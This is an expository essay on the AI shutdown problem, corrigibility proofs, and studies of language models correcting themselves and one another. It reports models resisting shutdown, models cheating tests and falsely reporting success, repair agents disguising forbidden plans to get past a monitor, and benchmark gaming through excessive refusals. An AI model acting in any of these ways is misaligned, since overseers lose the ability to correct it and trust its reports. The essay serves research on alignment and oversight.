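In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what kinds of preference lead an agent to interfere with a shutdown button. He proved three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead.

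The first theorem is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself and can tamper without giving up anything else it wants.

The second theorem shows how hard it is to have no such preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when runs are the same length. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to both. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each of these preferences gives it a reason to change how long it runs.

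Thornley's third theorem concerns patience, which makes an agent more useful. An agent with even a little patience will sometimes accept a worse result now for a better one later. Thornley showed that such an agent will, in some cases, also accept a worse result now to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

An agent that is sure to leave the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley proposes dropping completeness, the requirement that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often violate it. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may remain torn when the law firm offers another £500 a year, whereas an exactly indifferent person would now choose law. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap.

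*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the resulting design, in which an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. The agent that discovers facts would then prefer 5 facts to 4 in a short run but have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and lengthen a game by moving onto a button. The agents learned to choose almost at random between long and short games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for the length they got.

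This is encouraging, but a grid world contains no programmers whom the agent could deceive. Thornley also requires less of his agent than Soares and colleagues do of theirs, since his need not repair a broken button or let anyone change its goal.

### Five parts in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which Aran Nayebi first circulated in 2025, splits the utility function into five parts. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

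1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding side effects that close off options
5. doing its task well.

The agent multiplies each of the five scores by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a breach of safety. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any side effect that counts loses at least half a point. Weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting gets a first score of 1 and acting without approval gets −1, a difference of 20 after weighting. Acting can't gain on the second score, because in this model acting without approval means disabling the switch. It could gain at most 12 through truthfulness, 5 through side effects and 2 through the task, for a total of 19.

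Nayebi proved that an agent which maximises this total in a single step will wait, tell the truth and leave the switch working. If the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, the chance of a failure grows with the error. With the weights above and an agent that otherwise chooses perfectly, the chance is at most 12.8% when the error in the total is up to 0.01. When the error is 0.1, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

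The result for many steps needs stronger assumptions. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights and γ is the value of the next step relative to the present one. The smallest margin is always less than a quarter of M, so γ must be below 1/9. The proof therefore covers only agents for which a point two steps ahead is worth less than 1/81 of a point now. Thornley would expect such an impatient agent to be of little use.

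Nayebi requires the agent to copy all five parts into any agent it creates. This rule is sensible, but because it is built into the design, it doesn't show that the agent would choose to copy them. If an attacker overwrites the parts, no program can determine for every possible agent whether it will ever misbehave, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. To show that his agent benefits people on average, he had to assume that they switch it off whenever they should expect its plan to be worse than shutting down.

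### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that builders only have to get corrigibility approximately right at the start, although these proofs seem to require them to get every detail right. He reasons that an agent that knows its overseer's preferences approximately also knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so it will help to improve itself and will build more corrigible successors. He compared this with walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. Max Harms has similarly claimed that almost-corrigible systems will help their creators make them fully corrigible. Both call the range of starting points that lead to this result a basin of attraction.

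To illustrate what the claim requires, suppose an agent's corrigibility starts with an error of 0.2 and each round of repair multiplies that error by k. Nobody has measured either number.

| Rounds of repair | Error if k = 0.5 | Error if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.415 |
| 8 | 0.0008 | 0.860 |

In the second column, the agent and its designers halve the error with each repair. In the third, each repair does slightly more harm than good, perhaps because the agent steers its designers towards changes that suit its current goal.

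A basin also has an edge, because a worse agent probably helps less. If k were 0.6 plus twice the error, an agent that started with an error of 0.1 would have a k of 0.8 and improve, while one that started at 0.3 would have a k of 1.2 and get worse. "Close enough" would then mean an error below 0.2.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post from December 2025, argues that repair will soon stop making progress. It compares the problem to designing a cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. Leaks and drag are easy to find and fix there, but the ship has to survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear, and for that the builder needs a theory of waves, rust and human error. The storm stands for the point at which an AI has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

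The writer also thinks current training makes it easy to hide a fault. When developers see bad behaviour, they add examples of it to the training and the behaviour stops, but they don't know whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test. The AI may be willing to help, but it has to guess at its own future faults much as the developers do. He concludes that this approach is nearly certain to fail.

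That conclusion is stronger than his evidence, which is a list of design faults that could pass every test and his judgment of how plausible they are. He admits that looking for such faults may lead him to exaggerate the danger, but he thinks he may also understate it by failing to imagine others.

In the comments, one reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage in which the AI starts to run into problems and reports them. The writer replied that people usually stop endorsing a habit the moment they examine it, which leaves no time for a report. The reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, and have suspicions long before the final break. The writer accepted the comparison, likened the developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time, and agreed that this can sometimes work. So some faults may give a warning, and the remaining disagreement is about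 how many do.

The same reader asked whether the argument assumes that the AI has no underlying corrigible motive. The writer replied that this was closer to a conclusion than an assumption. He argued that many different motives would produce the same good behaviour in tests, and that nothing in the repair process selects the corrigible one. The smiley-face example has the same problem, with photographs instead of tests.

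Another commenter, who defended the basin, said that the people and the AI together have to make progress on average, and that the AI's help has to be trustworthy enough for the process to converge, which in the illustration means k has to be below 1. He also thought that testers could go out to sea a little at a time. But a third commenter, who had previously been optimistic about something like the basin, now agreed that there wasn't much of a basin.

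### How to find out whether k is below 1

A falling number of known faults is weak evidence that the total error is approaching zero. Suppose tests reveal 0.15 of the initial error of 0.2 and miss the other 0.05. If each round of correction halves the visible part and leaves the hidden part unchanged, the developers will measure a k of 0.5 every time, but the total error will go from 0.2 to 0.125, 0.0875 and 0.069, and never fall below 0.05.

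In a better test, one team could plant faults in a system, including some that appear only after the system gains new abilities or more freedom, and a second team could try to repair it without knowing what the faults are. The share of planted faults that remains after each round would give an estimate of k. Running the test with and without the system's help would show whether the system contributes to the repair, as Christiano expects. To find out whether a repair removed the cause of a fault, the first team would need to check it in situations very different from those the second team used.

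The estimate would have to stay below 1 as the system became more capable, and it would apply only to faults like the planted ones. A system that recognised the experiment might also behave well until the experiment ended. The defender of the basin suggested corroding a joint in warm seawater for a month and then testing its strength. A shipbuilder can do this because engineers know how rust and waves act on steel, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an agent's motives change as it learns. Experiments on trained language models have at least begun, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a finding that unfinished tasks lead some advanced models to resist shutdown.

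### How much has to be right

A corrigible agent's ordinary goal can still be badly wrong. A corrigible navigation unit with the goal "least time" would send the van past the school until the manager noticed, and would then let her replace the goal, so the correction comes from outside the unit. The manager has to know what a good route is and find out which route the van takes, so the unit's reports have to be truthful. She also has to act before the damage is done. Holtman warned that people might not survive the discovery of a loophole.

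The part that accepts correction is much smaller than a full account of what people want, but it has to work before anyone relies on it. Suppose a programmer reverses the sign of f in the chess robot. A press of the button is then worth 1 − 999 = −998 instead of 1,000, so the robot will guard the button. If it is a realistic agent, it will also try to stop anyone from correcting the sign. The programmer can still repair the robot if it is too weak to stop her, but then she succeeds because it is weak, not because it is corrigible.

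## Language models that correct themselves and each other

A language model writes by choosing one small piece of text after another. Its weights and the context, which is the text so far, including the user's question and the model's own reply, determine how likely each possible next piece is. The choice is usually a random draw, much like a throw of Turing's die. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and only the context changes. In training, a separate program scores the model's output or compares it with a target, and adjusts the weights.

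A language model's weights are its construction, and the context is its state. Suppose a model writes in the middle of a tax calculation that 17 × 24 is 418. If it later writes "that should be 408" and uses the new figure, it has repaired a defect of state. But if its weights make 418 a likely answer, it will tend to repeat the mistake in later conversations until retraining removes the tendency, because nothing it wrote in the first one changed the weights.

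### Checking an answer with the same weights

The simplest way to get a correction is to ask the model to review its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this approach without outside feedback. On reasoning problems, the models struggled to correct themselves, and their performance sometimes got worse.

A model's score can fall when it reviews its own answers, even if it is fairly good at repairing mistakes. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. When it reviews all its answers, it repairs a fifth of the wrong ones and spoils a tenth of the right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 7, so it ends with 69. If somebody tells it which answers are wrong and it reviews only those, it ends with 76. The model is equally good at repairing answers in both cases, but in the second it doesn't have to judge which ones need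 repair.

Huang and colleagues tested the models of 2023. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputed their conclusion, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) treated the failure as a "blind spot" for researchers to measure and reduce. Training has also changed since then. Developers now rely heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding, and reward the model when its final answer is right. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning, in which they often return to a doubtful step and redo it.

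The model has no answer key when it is in use, but the key used in training has already shaped its weights. Unlike the shop till, which kept its programmer's worked answers in memory, the model keeps only the habits that training rewarded for producing right answers. These habits let it correct its slips without outside help while its weights stay fixed. Such self-correction should work best on problems like the ones that had a key.

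An outside check helps only if the model can't get round it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts.

### Training a model on its own criticism

If a model can improve an answer by reviewing it, its developers can train it on the improved version. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests without becoming evasive, and they wanted to train it without human labels saying which answers were harmful. The method had two stages, the first consisting of steps 1 to 3 below:

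1. They took an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out harmful answers.
2. They asked it to criticise each answer by a written principle and then to rewrite it. They repeated this several times with principles drawn at random.
3. They trained a model on the final rewrites.
4. The new model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle.
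5. They trained a preference model, which gives any answer a score, on these choices together with human judgments of helpfulness.
6. They trained the model from step 3 by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its answer for invading the neighbour's privacy and possibly being illegal, and rewrites it to advise against getting into the wifi. These steps change only the model's context. The training program then uses the rewritten answer to change the weights, which makes the model more likely to give that answer straight away.

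Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored models trained to explain their refusals. But Bai and colleagues also wanted an assistant to be less evasive.

Scott Alexander's *Constitutional AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) says that the method's result felt like perpetual motion, as if someone could learn ethics by writing a textbook and then reading it. He attributed this to a model knowing much more about ethics than its behaviour shows. GPT-4 could write a good essay on why racism is bad and still give racist answers, because the knowledge behind the essay had little effect on the answers. In his account, Constitutional AI connects the two. He compared it to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which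 a patient who feels that everybody hates him learns to check the feeling against what he knows.

Loosemore's critics drew this distinction between understanding what people want and acting on it. Loosemore expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to start acting on its understanding by itself, but here engineers build a process that turns the model's judgments into changes to its weights. The method supports him in one respect, since a model can understand a vague sentence such as "remove harmful content" well enough to help correct its behaviour. It doesn't support his prediction that the machine would begin the repair.

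The standard came from several sources. Bai and colleagues wrote roughly ten principles. They said they had chosen these in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and they thought a wider group should develop such principles in future. Crowdworkers supplied the judgments of helpfulness. The principles used words like "toxic" and "unethical" without defining them, so the model had to apply what it had learned about these words from human writing.

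If the principles had been wrong, the same steps would have trained the model to follow them. Suppose one principle was that an answer should never make the user feel mistaken. If a user said that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and the model correctly replied that it is 6, the model would then criticize its reply and rewrite it to agree with the user. Training would make the model more likely to agree next time. A model that understood the principle better would apply it more thoroughly.

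### When self-agreement makes a fault worse

Training on a model's own output is now common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) points out that the developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 all used methods that generate several answers and select among them. The paper calls the wider family consistency training, which makes a model agree with itself across different samples or wordings of a question. Constitutional AI at least has written principles, but many of these methods have no standard apart from the model's own confidence, judgments or answers.

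Africa and Mani tested seven methods on 108 models that they had trained to have a known fault. One method picks the most confident of three answers, and another has the model improve its own draft. To produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, they trained models on conversations in which users gave correct divisors and the model confirmed them. They then tested whether the models would also confirm incorrect divisors.

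The effect depended on the fault. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. In about three-quarters of runs, two reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. Sycophancy usually got worse; it fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

They proved a simple condition for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to show the fault, selection makes it more common, and generating more answers makes it more common still. If they are less likely to show it, selection reduces it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user:

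| Scores of flattering answers | Chosen answer flatters, best of 3 | Chosen answer flatters, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always higher than the others | 65.7% | 97.2% |
| Unrelated to flattery | 30% | 30% |
| Always lower than the others | 2.7% | less than 0.001% |

Training a model on its own answers, without choosing among them, accounted for much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Selection did not explain most of what Africa and Mani saw. They think that pressure to be consistent tends to remove faults that come and go as the wording changes, and to strengthen those that are stable. The program that multiplied by 4 had a stable fault, so voting among its answers could only confirm it. Africa and Mani implanted the faults deliberately, so those that arise in ordinary training may respond differently. But the results still show that a model's agreement with itself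 isn't a safe substitute for a standard of correctness.

Alexander also argued that a model with a goal of its own to protect might not criticise its answers honestly. If asked to make an answer more ethical, it could reply that the answer was already ethical, or change it in a way that left its goal untouched. In some experiments, language models have acted to keep their existing preferences through training. Constitutional AI would be vulnerable to such a model because it relies on the model's own reading of the principles.

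### Models that repair other models

Developers can couple a faulty model to a second machine, as Ashby's proof allows, instead of relying on the model's criticism of itself. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreak failures in language models by training them further. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help to align themselves.

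A much larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to retrain small open models. These agents changed the small models' weights but not their own, whereas the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the code around a language model whose weights stayed fixed.

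Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that researchers had studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly have:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get the model to comply
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
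- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty.

For each fault they picked a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room for improvement, and three to five benchmarks for the agents to work on. People inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark before accepting it. The score for each benchmark was the share closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and 100%, so a model that went from 50% to 80% had closed 60% of the gap. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an overall score of 40%, and making no progress on one gives zero.

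Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a proposal for a training method. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

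According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each of the ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the researchers had withheld from the agents, which was either a different benchmark or a separate part of one the agents were already working on. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the untrained models on nearly every test in Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation.

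Almost three-quarters of the methods trained the faulty model on its own text. For deception, the best method began with facts the model stated correctly when not under pressure, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It then trained the model to give the same answer when a user offered money for a different one or put "the capital is Sydney" into a passage for it to continue. Other examples used the same wording but replaced the false statement with a true one, so that the model would learn to respond to whether the statement was true instead of contradicting everything. This is a form of consistency training. The right answers came from the faulty model, much as the correction for a bad entry in Blum's program came from its sound entries, but the researchers used outside benchmarks to judge whether the training had worked.

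Sycophancy was among the hardest faults to repair, and the best method closed only 26.4% of the gap. The agents nearly always proposed training the model on its own answers with the flattery removed. Many proposals produced these answers by shifting the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with flattery.

As a side effect of the repairs, the models' scores for following detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says the repairs did not degrade the models' capabilities. These methods passed the capability check because it had too few test questions to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

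In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit of ten faults. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released had closed 72%, though its training had many other aims. The basin claim depends on repairs like this one, in which a system helps to correct its successor. But this was a single step, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on the same audit that measured its success.

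### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had published on at least one of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and for all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

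The researchers and the agents did different tasks. Each researcher submitted a written proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try something, read the score and try again. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck in noisy tests. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero after the capability check, so an agent needed only one acceptable method with a positive score to win. Someone allowed to run the experiment once or twice might have fixed one of those faults in an afternoon.

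In Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which results are compared. The agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. The agents' average includes only their best results, whereas the human average includes both weak and strong proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

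Chen and colleagues see a division of labour between people and agents rather than a direct contest. People choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. That suggests people aren't much needed to choose a direction once the benchmarks exist, but the experiment didn't test whether agents could choose good benchmarks.

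### If the measure shares the fault

Claude models did much of both the repair and the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.8 designed the repairs, approved the code and confirmed cases of cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the Petri audits on the small models and judged the conversations. Suppose both models classify an answer as honest if every sentence in it is true, even when it omits a fact the user needed. An agent could then teach a model to mislead by omission, and neither the monitor nor the judge would flag it.

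Bowkis and colleagues had warned about errors of this type three months earlier. AI research agents that share weights, data and training are likely to make related mistakes, so several favourable results may be little better evidence than one. The agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden aim, as "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test can see the name. The paper argues about what could go wrong, and there are few measurements so far of how often it does. Its argument also mainly concerns research without a clear criterion of success, a kind of research that Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided.

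Their benchmarks give some protection, because other research groups made them and many have fixed right answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's alignment blog, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. In the version with "well-characterized" in its title, they refer more cautiously to benchmarks chosen in advance. The caution is justified, since fallible humans wrote and selected the benchmarks, and language models grade some of the answers.

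Chen and colleagues also ran trials that show the effect of a poor standard. When they gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not worked on, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. With a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 28.6%. In this trial and a similar one, some of the rejected models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

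A separate check caught those models because the researchers knew that refusing everything is an easy way to look safe. For the larger models they added checks for other tricks they could foresee, such as producing gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless. They also looked for cheating by the agents in the records of 1,601 methods and found it in 39. In most of these, the agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance, but in a few they had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor.

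The audits provide more evidence that benchmark scores can improve much more than behaviour does. The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. In Petri, which scores from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the method chosen for testing improved the score from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way to a perfect 1. A method from the middle of the ranking did equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may not be able to improve much further, or that gains may continue too slowly for the experiment to detect.

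It would be useful to have models from other developers, as well as people, grade a sample of the same conversations. If they marked down answers that Claude had passed, that would expose a fault specific to Claude. But models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it looks, and people could still miss a fault they all shared.

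### Which defects these were

The results can be sorted as follows, although the second column involves some guesswork.

| Correction | Kind of defect | What carried out the repair | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model fixes a slip in its own answer | State | The model, with fixed weights | Habits formed in training, often with an answer key |
| Constitutional AI | Probably objective | A training program, using the model's criticism | Written principles, the model's reading of them, crowdworkers |
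| Consistency training | Varies with the fault | A training program | Mostly the model's own answers or scores |
| Agents repair hallucination | Probably method | Claude agents and a training program | Benchmarks chosen by people |
| Agents repair deception or power seeking | Possibly objective | Claude agents and a training program | Benchmarks chosen by people, audits by Claude |

Finding the cause of a language model's error involves guesswork because the model has no goal written down anywhere, and tests show only its behavior. If it agrees with a user that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, it may be bad at arithmetic or it may have learned to please. If it answers 6 when asked again without the user's opinion, arithmetic wasn't the problem. The main benchmark for deception similarly compares what a model says under pressure with what it says in a neutral setting. This comparison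 can't show whether the model pursues approval as a goal or merely has a habit of agreeing. Retraining might remove the habit in familiar situations but leave such a goal in place.

If the system is defined as the model alone, every change to its weights is external correction, since no model here retrained itself. But a company could deliver a model, repairing agents, a training program and a set of benchmarks as one system. That system could correct even a wrong objective internally, as long as the benchmarks could detect that the objective was wrong.

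Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can do nothing about a fault that has no benchmark because it is new or too rare to have attracted attention. They propose training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of AI from those of earlier generations. The model would be trained on faults that people had already recognised, so it might predict new versions of these well but still miss a kind of fault that nobody had yet recognised as a fault.
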